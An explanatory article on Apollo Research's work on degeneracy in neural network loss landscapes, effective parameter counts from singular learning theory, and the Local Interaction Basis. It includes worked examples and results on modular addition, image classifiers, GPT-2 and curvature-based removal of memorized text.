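# Loss-landscape degeneracy, the Local Interaction Basis and the move to parameter decomposition at Apollo Research

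## Why many parameter settings compute the same function, and how to count the ones that matter

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its training data. No programmer writes the procedure that the trained network follows, and a list of its parameters does not reveal it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from the parameters and the intermediate values the network computes.

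In May 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published two companion papers on degeneracy in neural networks, meaning that many different parameter settings compute the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argued that degeneracy is part of the reason networks are hard to reverse engineer. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turned this argument into a method and tested it, with some success on small models and very little on language models. Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of both papers, developed the theory with contributions from Jake Mendel, who led the writing, and Kaarel Hänni of Cadenza Labs.

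If many parameter settings compute the same function, many of their differences are accidents of training, and someone who studies only one setting cannot easily tell those accidents from the mechanism. The theory paper therefore aims for a parameterization-invariant description, one that is the same for every setting that computes the same function. Its authors expected such a description to be easier to interpret because it would omit the parts that don't affect the output. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Apollo Research's short summary of both papers, gives two reasons for using the loss as a guide. First, training lowers the loss, so the loss must determine what a network learns. Second, trained networks do well on new data, and a good interpretation should help explain why.

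### Activations, features and superposition

On a given input, each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers called activations, one per neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpreting the vector one neuron at a time tends to fail. Researchers have therefore turned to features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and causally influences how the network expresses it. In practice the structure is usually a direction, which is a particular mix of neurons.

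Principal component analysis (PCA) is an old, fast and stable way of choosing directions. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most over a dataset, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. But activations can vary a lot along a direction that isn't a meaningful unit, and Barez and colleagues note that real features often overlap, whereas principal components must be at right angles to each other.

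PCA also cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, and a network may have more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra features by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which works because few features are active at once. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighboring features are both active at strength 1, reading off either one gives 1.31 instead of 1. This error is tolerable if neighboring features are rarely active together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons with several meanings can also arise without it. In the companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the simpler possibility that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

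### Freedom inside an attention head

Degeneracy is easiest to see in an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. The head multiplies the vector at each position by a value matrix, W_V, to get a shorter vector. It then takes a weighted average of these shorter vectors over the positions and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O. For fixed averaging weights, the averaging is linear, so W_V and W_O affect the output only through their product, W_O W_V.

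Doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, replacing W_V with A W_V and W_O with W_O A⁻¹ has no effect on the output, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. If the shorter vector has 64 entries, A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the head has that many free directions, which are directions in parameter space along which the network's outputs stay the same. An individual entry of W_V means little, because training could have arrived at a quite different value.

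This freedom exists in every transformer, whatever its training data, and is harmless once known because researchers can study the product of the two matrices instead of each matrix separately. The theory paper is mostly about further degeneracy that depends on what a particular network has learned, and so can't be identified from the architecture alone. Bushnaq and colleagues identified three sources: linear dependence among activations, linear dependence among gradients, and neurons that switch on for the same inputs. They did not think this list was complete, so they also wanted a way to measure the total degeneracy without knowing its sources.

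### Counting parameters by volume

They took the measure from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space around a solution where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε decreases, V(ε) shrinks at a rate that depends on how many parameters matter.

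Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance along k directions and does not depend on the others at all. Keeping the loss below ε then confines the parameters to a width proportional to √ε along each of the k directions, and leaves them free along the rest. The volume is proportional to ε^(k/2). To extract the exponent, one takes the slope of log V against log ε:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε

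Here λ = k/2, so 2λ equals k, the number of parameters that matter. For a network with N parameters and N_free free directions, 2λ = N − N_free. Standard theory lets ε go to zero and calls the limit the learning coefficient. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) restrict the volume to the neighborhood of a single minimum, which gives a coefficient for one trained network instead of the whole landscape. They also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved. They prove that the coefficient does not change under a smooth, invertible change of variables, which is necessary if we want to ignore differences in parameterization.

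The rank of the loss's matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) counts the directions in which the loss curves upward. It takes less computation and gives the same number in the simple case above, but not in some others. Lau and colleagues give the loss w₁²w₂⁴ as an example. At the point (0, 0) all its second derivatives are zero, so the rank is zero, which would mean that no parameters matter. The volume, however, shrinks as ε^(1/4), so 2λ is one half. Moving either parameter alone from (0, 0) leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it, and this affects the volume but not the second derivatives at that point.

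### Why training might prefer degenerate solutions

Singular learning theory also predicts which solutions a learner will end up with. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and reweights it as data come in. After n data points, each setting has a weight proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where L is its loss. The total weight of a region then depends on how low the loss gets there and on how much volume lies close to the minimum. In the formula that Lau and colleagues use, minus the logarithm of a region's total weight is, to leading order,

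nL + λ log n

The effect of a difference in loss grows in proportion to n, while the effect of a difference in λ grows only in proportion to log n. So λ determines which solution has more weight when their losses are equal or very close. If two solutions have the same loss, then after n = 1,000 data points a solution with λ = 10 has about 1,000², or a million, times the weight of a less degenerate one with λ = 12, ignoring constants. The more degenerate solution is also expected to do better on new data, because the learner's expected error there is about λ/n.

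These theorems hold for Bayesian learners, in the limit of unlimited data and at a minimum of the loss. Real networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which follows one path downhill using small batches of a finite dataset and often stops before reaching a minimum. Whether it selects solutions in the same way as a Bayesian learner is, as Levine puts it, "a central open question". In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview Filan published, Hoogland, who directs Timaeus, a research organization that applies the theory, described the transfer from Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent as something to test.

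Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. They estimated λ by sampling parameters near each solution and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower λ and better accuracy on test images, even though training loss ended close to zero in most runs. These results fit the idea that ordinary training can favor degenerate solutions, but they do not establish that a low λ caused the better accuracy, or that gradient descent favors solutions according to the Bayesian formula.

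### From equal loss to equal behavior

The theory paper needs less than this because it aims only to count the ways to change a given network without changing the function it computes. The standard coefficient is awkward for that purpose regardless of how training works.

To begin with, equal loss does not mean equal behavior. Two classifiers can each get a tenth of their images wrong, but different ones. A measure based on the training loss would count the move from one to the other as free, although the function has changed. The coefficient is also only well defined at a minimum, where most networks of interest are not. Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by replacing the training loss with what they call the behavioral loss. For a network with parameters θ*, and any other parameters θ, it is the average squared difference between the two sets of outputs on the training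 data:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

This loss is used only for measurement, not for training. It is zero exactly when the outputs agree on every training input, so different functions no longer count as equivalent because they have similar scores. Because the loss is never negative and is zero at θ*, the network there is always at a minimum, no matter how early training stopped. The squared difference is used for convenience, and the authors suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between probability distributions, may be more suitable for language models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes much the same replacement, using that divergence, to study networks far from a minimum.

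The behavioral loss still covers only the data it is measured on. Two networks can agree on all of their training data but use different mechanisms and disagree on other inputs. A description that treats them as the same would miss an important difference for anyone worried about how a network behaves in new situations.

The other change is that Bushnaq and colleagues kept the threshold ε at a chosen positive value instead of letting it go to zero. Standard theory takes that limit because, with unlimited data, a Bayesian learner puts all its probability on the settings with the lowest loss. With finite data, the probability stays spread over a region of low loss. Bushnaq and colleagues also view a network trained for a finite time as an algorithm plus some noise. They point to small transformers trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a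 fixed number), where removing certain parts improves the loss. Two such networks that behave identically after the removal should count as the same network up to noise, but the standard coefficient cannot count them that way because only exact equivalences remain as ε goes to zero.

With both changes in place they defined the effective parameter count of a network as twice the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss at the threshold ε:

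N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

They then conjectured, without proof, that a fully parameterization-invariant description, accurate up to noise of size ε, would need exactly this many parameters. If the conjecture is true, this count is the size to aim for, and any parameters a description has beyond it are superfluous.

### A loss with one parameter

The paper illustrates the role of the threshold with a loss that has a single parameter w:

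L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, with c much smaller than 1

One can read this as the behavioral loss of a tiny network with two outputs, cw and w², compared with the same network at w = 0. The parameter has a weak linear effect on the first output and a quadratic effect on the second.

The region where the loss is below ε is an interval from −w to w, with w chosen so that L(w) = ε. Its volume is simply its length, V = 2w. A small change in ε moves the endpoint by dw/dε = 1/L′(w), so d log V/dε = 1/(w L′(w)), and multiplying by ε = L(w) gives

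λ = L(w) / (w L′(w)) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²)

When w is much larger than c, this is close to 1/4, as it would be for w⁴ alone. When w is much smaller than c, it is close to 1/2, the value for an ordinary quadratic loss. The two terms of the loss balance at w = c, where each equals c⁴, so the changeover happens at a loss of order c⁴. (The paper as posted online prints c^(1/4) here, which is a slip.) For c = 0.1 the changeover lies around 0.0001, and solving L(w) = ε gives these values:

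| Threshold ε | Endpoint w | Effective parameter count 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.52 |
| 0.0002 | 0.100 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00995 | 0.99 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0010 | 1.00 |

At a coarse threshold, the weak quadratic term hardly affects the volume, so the network appears to have about half a parameter. At a fine threshold, the same network has one whole parameter. The fractional counts also make the conjecture hard to take quite literally, because no description contains 0.52 of a parameter. Outside the simple quadratic case, the count is better understood as a measure of how tightly the network's behavior constrains its parameters.

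A count of the parameters that matter therefore means little until ε is fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues left open how to fix it, but advised choosing a value that suits the question. For several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, for example, a threshold about as large as the variation between them might be appropriate. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), written after Bushnaq had moved to the company Goodfire, returns to finite thresholds in a bound on the prediction errors of a Bayesian learner. In that bound, a smaller tolerance requires more bits to specify the parameters, while a larger one adds error on every data point, and the tolerance that best balances the two shrinks as the amount of data grows. But this tolerance limits the largest discrepancy over all possible inputs, whereas the behavioral loss averages over the training data, so the bound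 does not provide a rule for choosing ε.

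## Three sources of degeneracy and the basis built to remove them

Consider a single weight W_ij, which connects activation f_j in one layer to unit i in the next. The unit adds up its weighted inputs to get p_i = Σ_j W_ij f_j, called its preactivation, and then applies a nonlinear function. A small change to the weight changes p_i in proportion to f_j, and the change in p_i carries through to the outputs. By the chain rule, the effect on output y_k for an input x is

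∂y_k(x) / ∂W_ij = J_ki(x) · f_j(x)

where J_ki is the derivative of output k with respect to p_i. The matrix of these derivatives is the Jacobian. At the trained parameters, the Hessian of the behavioral loss consists of averaged products of these gradients, so it is zero along any direction in which the gradients cancel on every training input. The cancellation can come from the activations or from the Jacobian, and this is how Bushnaq and colleagues derived the first two of their three sources of degeneracy.

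### Dependent activations and dependent Jacobians

Suppose a layer has three activations, f₁, f₂ and f₃, and f₃ = f₁ + f₂ on every training input. If we add any number t to the first two weights of a unit in the next layer and subtract t from its third, the unit's preactivation changes by t(f₁ + f₂ − f₃), which is zero. We can choose t separately for each unit, so each linear dependence among the activations gives as many free directions as the next layer has units.

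Real activations are never exactly linearly dependent, but PCA can find directions along which they are nearly zero. If activations along a direction have typical size s, changing a weight on that direction by δ raises the behavioral loss by roughly s²δ². When s is below √ε, the weight can change by about 1 while the increase in loss stays below a threshold ε. For ε = 0.0001, this applies to directions with s below 0.01.

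A dependence that holds on the training data may fail on other inputs, and the supposedly free weights would then matter. Bushnaq and colleagues answered that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weights on a direction that never varies in training do nothing to lower the loss, so the penalty shrinks them toward zero, and the direction will have little effect on the network if it appears later.

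Jacobians can also be dependent. Suppose that, on every training input, raising p₁ slightly and lowering p₂ by the same amount has no effect on any output. Then slightly raising the weight from any one incoming activation to p₁, and lowering its weight to p₂ by the same amount, has no effect either, so the Hessian is zero along one direction for each incoming activation.

These directions may give less freedom than the second derivatives suggest, because the Jacobian describes only very small changes. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight, set to zero, and its preactivation affects the output only through its square. The derivative of the output with respect to that weight is zero, but a sizable change to the weight still alters the output. The loss rises with the fourth power of the weight, so the weight counts as half a parameter even though it adds nothing to the rank of the Hessian.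 The rank is therefore only a lower bound on the effective parameter count.

Suppose three activations feed four units through 12 weights. If one activation is the sum of the other two, each unit has one free direction in its weights, which leaves 12 − 4 = 8 directions that matter. If the Jacobians also span only three of their four dimensions, each activation has one direction of zero curvature, for three in total. The two sets share one direction, which uses both dependencies, so together they contain 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 directions. At most six directions with any curvature remain, which equals the two activation dimensions times the three Jacobian dimensions. The effective parameter count can still be higher than six if some of the flat directions from the Jacobians aren't truly free.

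### Neurons that switch on together

A ReLU neuron outputs its preactivation when this is positive, and zero otherwise. Bushnaq and colleagues call two neurons in a layer synchronized if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. Such a pair behaves like a small linear layer that turns on and off as a whole. One can mix the two neurons' incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, much as with the value and output matrices of an attention head. The mixing coefficients must be non-negative, so that two positive preactivations stay positive and two negative ones stay negative.

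A block of s synchronized neurons has s² free directions if their preactivations are linearly independent. The neurons would have s of these in any ReLU network, because doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output. Synchronization therefore adds s² − s free directions, which is two for two neurons and 90 for ten. If a whole layer is synchronized, the next weight matrix could do the layer's computation alone, and the layer adds essentially nothing to the effective parameter count.

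Attention heads can also be synchronized. If two heads in the same layer always use the same averaging weights, one can mix their value vectors. With vectors of 64 entries, this gives up to 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions beyond the 4,096 that each head already has.

### Fewer parameters, fewer interactions

Removing this freedom would help interpretability if the resulting description were simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues proved one result of this kind for fully connected ReLU networks. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are variables in each layer and whose edges are interactions between adjacent layers. One can choose the variables so that at least one interaction is absent for every parameter made redundant by dependent activations or synchronized neurons, not counting the rescaling that every ReLU network allows.

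In the example above, a unit with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ computes

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃(f₁ + f₂) = (w₁ + w₃)f₁ + (w₂ + w₃)f₂

The third activation can therefore be disconnected from all four units, which removes one interaction for each of the four free directions. Two synchronized neurons might have preactivations 2f₁ + f₂ and f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are never negative. Both neurons are on whenever either input is positive. The first output minus the second is f₁, and twice the second minus the first is f₂. Using these combinations as the variables removes two of the four connections, again one for each free direction beyond the rescaling. In larger blocks, the neurons' shared on/off state may still depend on many inputs, so the remaining connections describe the computation only while that state doesn't change.

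The proof repeats both steps from the first layer to the last. The paper presents this procedure as a first example and does not recommend it for practical use, since it is cumbersome to extend to approximate dependencies. It also doesn't cover dependent Jacobians. Even a graph with many missing edges can be hard to understand.

### Why modular networks might be more degenerate

The theory paper also argues that modular networks, whose parts interact little, should be more degenerate than others. If training is biased toward degenerate solutions, trained networks should tend to be modular, and researchers could study them one part at a time.

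The argument depends on whether free directions interfere with each other. With three parameters and the loss w₁², w₂ and w₃ can both take any value without changing the loss, so there are two free directions and the effective parameter count is 1. With two parameters and the loss w₁²w₂², each parameter is free only while the other is zero, so the points of zero loss form a cross. The effective parameter count then approaches 1 as the threshold shrinks, whereas it would be 0 if the two free directions were independent.

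If two parts of a network are not connected, changing the parameters of one cannot affect which changes are free in the other, so their degrees of freedom add up. If some activations in the first part feed into the second, a change to the first part may alter what the second part receives. Only free directions that also leave these connecting activations unchanged are sure not to interfere, and each further connecting activation adds a constraint.

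Weak connections should count for less. If a connecting activation changes by δ and reaches the second part through a weight w, the loss rises by roughly w²δ². Keeping the loss below ε only requires keeping δ² below ε/w², a looser threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the number of degrees of freedom a connection removes is

γ = γ₁ · (1 − 2 log w / log ε)

where γ₁ is the number removed by a connection of strength 1. At ε = 0.0001, a connection of 0.1 counts half as much as a connection of 1, and one of 0.01 or less counts as none. Two connections of 0.1 are thus as costly as a single connection of 1, although their strengths add up to only 0.2. To find modules, one would divide the network so as to minimize the sum of log(w/√ε) over the connections between parts.

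The authors called the formula a rough starting guess. It assumes that the constraints are independent and would all have the same effect at full strength. They acknowledged that the broader argument holds the weights between the parts fixed, and so ignores any freedom to change them. They added that non-modular networks might be far more numerous among the good solutions, or have lower effective parameter counts for some other reason. They knew of no compelling reason to expect this, but they didn't claim that modular networks reliably have lower counts.

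### Deriving the interaction basis

The interaction basis is a more practical way to remove degeneracy, and works with approximate dependencies. It starts from the Hessian for one layer's weights, which is an average over inputs of activations multiplied by Jacobians:

H = average of [ f_j f_j′ · Σ_k J_ki J_ki′ ]

For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, H has a trillion entries. Two assumptions make it manageable. One is that activations and Jacobians are independent over the data, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The other is that interactions between the weights of different layers can be ignored. Together they give

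H ≈ [ average of f_j f_j′ ] · [ average of Σ_k J_ki J_ki′ ]

The first bracket is an activation matrix, G, and the second is a Jacobian matrix, K. Each has only a million entries in this example. Their eigenvectors (the directions that a matrix only stretches) combine to give the eigenvectors of the approximate Hessian. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced this approximation, known as K-FAC, in 2015 to speed up training.

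The independence assumption is strong. Suppose a weight's activation is 1 and its Jacobian 0 on half of the inputs, and the reverse on the other half. The product is always zero, so the weight has no curvature. But each squared factor averages one half, so the approximation gives a curvature of one quarter. A network that uses different parts for different inputs could have many weights like this. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that dropping the assumptions might require an overcomplete basis, one with more directions than the layer has dimensions, which would connect the theory to superposition.

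To get axes for the activations, they replaced K with a matrix M, which uses the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's own activations. M takes account of the weight matrix as well, so directions that the weights map to zero also drop out. The basis then makes G and M diagonal at the same time:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, drop those with zero size, and rescale the rest so that each has an average square of 1. This is called whitening, and it turns G into the identity matrix.
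2. Express M in the whitened coordinates and rotate the axes to its eigenvectors. A rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged, so G stays diagonal while M becomes diagonal too.
3. Drop the directions for which M is zero, because they have no effect on the outputs to first order, and rescale the others.

Suppose two activations have mean squares of 100 and 1. One output equals 0.1 times the first activation, and another output equals 3 times the second. PCA ranks the first activation far ahead of the second. After whitening, the entries of M are 100 × 0.1² = 1 for the first activation and 1 × 3² = 9 for the second, so the interaction basis ranks the second activation first. If the outputs did not depend on the first activation, the basis would drop it.

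The basis doesn't depend on which linear coordinates one starts from. For any invertible matrix R, replacing the activations f with Rf and the weights W with WR⁻¹ changes at most the signs of the axes, unless whitened M has repeated eigenvalues, in which case the axes within each set of equal eigenvalues are arbitrary. PCA doesn't have this property, since multiplying one activation by ten can change all of the principal components. However, invariance to linear changes of coordinates is much weaker than the full parameterization-invariance the theory aims for.

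In a network with no nonlinear functions, each feature in the interaction basis affects exactly one feature in the next layer. With suitable scaling, every layer has the same features, which are the principal components of the output. This makes sense because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix, and the layers in between compute nothing new. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't know whether the basis also disentangles interactions in nonlinear networks.

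The basis also does not address synchronized neurons, which the theory links to sparse interactions. The proof about absent interactions relies on dependent activations and synchronized neurons, whereas the basis removes dependent activations and dependent Jacobians, which Apollo Research assumed in the companion paper to be the main sources of freedom. Testing the basis therefore provides little evidence about synchronized neurons.

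### Later work with the same approximation

Bushnaq later worked with K-FAC again at Goodfire, as a co-author of *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). The team split weight matrices into components, ranked these by estimated curvature, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. They measured the curvature with labels sampled from the model's own predictions, which makes it the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original outputs. This divergence is close to the version of the behavioral loss that the theory paper had suggested for language models.

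When a model has memorized a passage, its loss on that passage is very sensitive to weight changes in certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so changing the weights along any one of them has little effect on the loss averaged over the whole dataset. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* contrasts this with mechanisms that many inputs share, whose effects add up. Memorized material should therefore lie mostly in directions where the average loss looks flat.

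To test this, Merullo and colleagues collected activations and gradients on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. In three of its layers they kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature in two of the weight matrices, and set the rest to zero. Exact recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations that played no part in tuning the method, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% for BalancedSubnet, a method trained on examples of what to forget. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions of ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

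| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, but barely changed on some of the most frequent relations.

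The team also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. After a similar edit, the rate at which it repeated these labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the rate at which it gave the correct label on those images rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

It is less clear how much of this depends on curvature. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest singular components of the weights without using any data, did almost as well on the 7B model. It left 17.5% of the quotations recited, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method did better on a 1B model (27.7% against 39.6%) and on images. The researchers needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, and Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature".

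The results are a reason for caution about which changes in loss the theory of degeneracy treats as negligible. The behavioral loss is also an average over inputs, so a parameter change that alters the output on one input in a million, with a squared difference of 100, adds only 0.0001 to it. A description that ignores changes of that size could leave out much of what a language model knows.

K-FAC assumes that activations and gradients are independent, but *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that in practice they are not. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a common correction, which keeps the K-FAC directions but re-estimates the curvature along each one with another pass over the data. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) avoided the independence assumption by computing the exact curvature matrix for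 each layer of a small image classifier, which they had made memorize 500 images of random noise. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on real images but below 30% on the noise images. They found no separation between real and noise images in the last layer.

In a second experiment with wrong labels, the separation was clearer when Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature only on correctly labeled images. So the link between flatness and memorization doesn't depend on K-FAC, but it varies with the layer and the data. They too ignored correlations between layers, so their experiments don't test the other assumption.

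*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) use K-FAC for the opposite purpose. They confine new edits to low-curvature directions, where changes should least disturb a language model's existing abilities. Given what Merullo and colleagues found in those directions, such edits could still damage rare facts missing from the data used to measure the curvature.

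## How the Local Interaction Basis works and what its tests found

The interaction basis measures a direction's importance by its effect on the network's final output. Apollo Research mostly experimented with the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), which uses the effect on the next layer instead. This takes less computation and suits the aim of finding features that interact sparsely with those in adjacent layers. The two methods gave nearly the same results. In one small transformer, the researchers could preserve the network's accuracy with 133 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer (the layer of ordinary neurons that follows attention) using the LIB, compared with 131 and 82 using the interaction basis.

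### Working backwards from the last layer

The procedure starts at the last layer, where it only centers the activations, by subtracting their averages, and rotates the axes to the principal components. It then moves back one layer at a time and repeats four steps:

1. Center and whiten the activations, and drop directions with almost no variance.
2. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's LIB features with respect to these whitened activations. Stack the Jacobians into one tall matrix, with a row for each next-layer feature on each input.
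3. Rotate the axes to the right singular vectors of this matrix. The first is the direction in which a small change has the largest mean squared effect on the next layer's features. The second has the largest effect among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.
4. Drop the directions that have no effect, and multiply each of the others by its singular value, which measures its importance to the next layer.

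For a layer with activations f and average activations f̄, the LIB features are

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U (f − f̄)

where U and D contain the principal components and their variances, and V and Λ contain the singular vectors and their mean squared effects.

For the last step, Bushnaq and colleagues divide by Λ^(1/2) in their main text but multiply by it in an appendix. The companion paper that tested the method also multiplies. The choice affects only the lengths of the axes in the global version, but in LIB it can also affect their directions, because each layer's Jacobians are derivatives of features that the previous step has already scaled. Multiplying gives more weight to directions that affect features important later in the network, as intended, while dividing gives them less.

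Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, f₁ with variance 100 and f₂ with variance 1, and the next layer has a single feature equal to 2f₂. PCA ranks f₁ first, although the next layer doesn't depend on it. After whitening, the Jacobian is (0, 2) on every input, so LIB drops f₁ and keeps 2f₂.

In this example the Jacobian is the same for every input. In a nonlinear network it varies with the input, but the method has to use the same rotation for all inputs. The singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for any single input, but the researchers did not prove that they do so for a whole dataset.

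Transformers need a further approximation because a feature at one position in a text can affect features at other positions. A text of 1,024 tokens has about a million pairs of positions. The researchers therefore gave each position in the next layer a random plus or minus sign, added up the features with these signs, and differentiated the sum. The unwanted cross terms cancel on average, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. They used one set of random signs per text, since any extra computation was better used to process more text.

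### Measuring interactions and removing them

Once each layer has its features, one can draw the network as a graph, with features as nodes and interactions between adjacent layers as edges. The researchers measured interactions with integrated gradients, a method for dividing up a function's output among its inputs. If F_i is the function that computes feature i from the previous layer's features f, the contribution of feature j on input x is

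A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂f_j)(α f(x)) dα

The integral averages the derivative along a straight path from zero to the actual features. For example, if F = f₁f₂ with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 3, the derivative with respect to f₁ rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5, so f₁ contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The contribution of f₂ is also 3, and the two add up to the output of 6. Multiplying each feature by its derivative at the endpoint alone would give 6 for each, or 12 in total.

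For ReLU neurons the derivative is constant along the path, so evaluating it once is enough. The researchers used the same shortcut for the smoother neurons in language models, where it is only approximate. They measured the strength of each interaction as the root mean square of its contributions over the dataset, so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel.

The researchers tested sparsity by edge ablation, which removes individual interactions between features. To remove the interaction from feature j to feature i, they computed the next layer with j set to zero and kept only the result for i. They took the other next-layer features from an ordinary run and passed the combination through the rest of the network, so j could still affect every next-layer feature except i. They then removed interactions from weakest to strongest to find the largest number they could remove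 while keeping performance above a threshold. If the strengths are a poor guide to importance, this test will make a basis seem denser than it is. It can also put the network into states that never occur in normal use.

The researchers looked for modules by applying a standard clustering algorithm to the logarithms of the interaction strengths, following the theory paper's argument that connections between modules add up logarithmically.

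### Tests on modular addition

The first test used one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier work had shown how such networks solve the task. They represent the numbers as waves, and give each candidate answer a a score like

cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113)

for some frequency k. The score is highest, at 1, when a is the correct answer. For k = 1, the neighboring answers score 0.998, so networks combine several frequencies to make the correct one stand out. This makes it possible to check a proposed feature by decomposing it into waves and seeing which frequencies it contains.

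Apollo Research trained five networks from different random seeds, all of which reached 100% accuracy. The researchers inspected the 25 top-ranked features in each basis between the attention and MLP layers of each network, and counted those that received input from the previous layer but had no visible effect on the next. They reported three such features for LIB and 14 for PCA, although their PCA list has 15. This agrees with the two-activation example, but they made the count roughly, by eye, and none of these features ranked among the top 15 in its network. PCA also kept many irrelevant features just before the final linear step. The researchers considered this less interesting because running PCA after that step would avoid it.

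LIB's features were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. The researchers counted how many of the top ten features in each layer had more than 90% of their variance at a single frequency. Four of the five networks combined had 61 such features with LIB and 63 with PCA. LIB's overall lead came entirely from the fifth network, where it had 13 and PCA had five.

The results on sparsity were mixed too. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three. In one network, the clustering algorithm found modules that mostly matched the frequencies 49, 38 and 36. The researchers had picked this network as the clearest of the five and adjusted one of the algorithm's settings for it. They concluded that the algorithm did not reliably find such modules.

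### Tests on an image classifier

LIB did better on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. These networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 46.6–48.4% of test images correctly, somewhat better than the 41% a simple linear classifier achieves. LIB needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer and for all five random seeds. In the network the researchers describe in detail, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy, compared with 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible interactions between the two hidden layers.

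The strongest interactions in this network formed a path from the pixels to the output. Each feature on the path distinguished animals from vehicles, two groups that cover all the classes. The researchers measured this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle, where 0.5 is chance. The last feature on the path had an AUROC of 0.932, nearly as high as the full network's 0.946. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

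However, the animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest might have been noise, or the direction might have had a second function. To find out, the researchers replaced the direction's value on each image with the average for the image's true group, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention gives the network part of the correct answer, so it couldn't be used to improve accuracy in practice. But the gain does show that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. It also suggests that the removed variation was mostly noise, though it could have masked the loss of a minor second function.

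### Tests on language models

The researchers then applied LIB to GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters and 768 dimensions in its main activation vector, and to TinyStories-1M, which has one million parameters and 64 dimensions. They concentrated on GPT2-small.

The first four LIB directions in one of the model's middle layers were easy to interpret, because about 97% of their variance depended only on a token's position in the text. The first direction marked the first position, the second rose steadily with position, and the third and fourth varied with position in waves. PCA found very similar directions, so this result did not depend on LIB's additional rotation.

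Most of the other directions they examined had no clear interpretation. Direction 105 was most active on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but also on other tokens. The strongest examples for direction 109 were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of one graphics card. A label based on them would have been misleading, because it would not have explained the tokens on which the direction was moderately active. The PCA directions were about as hard to interpret.

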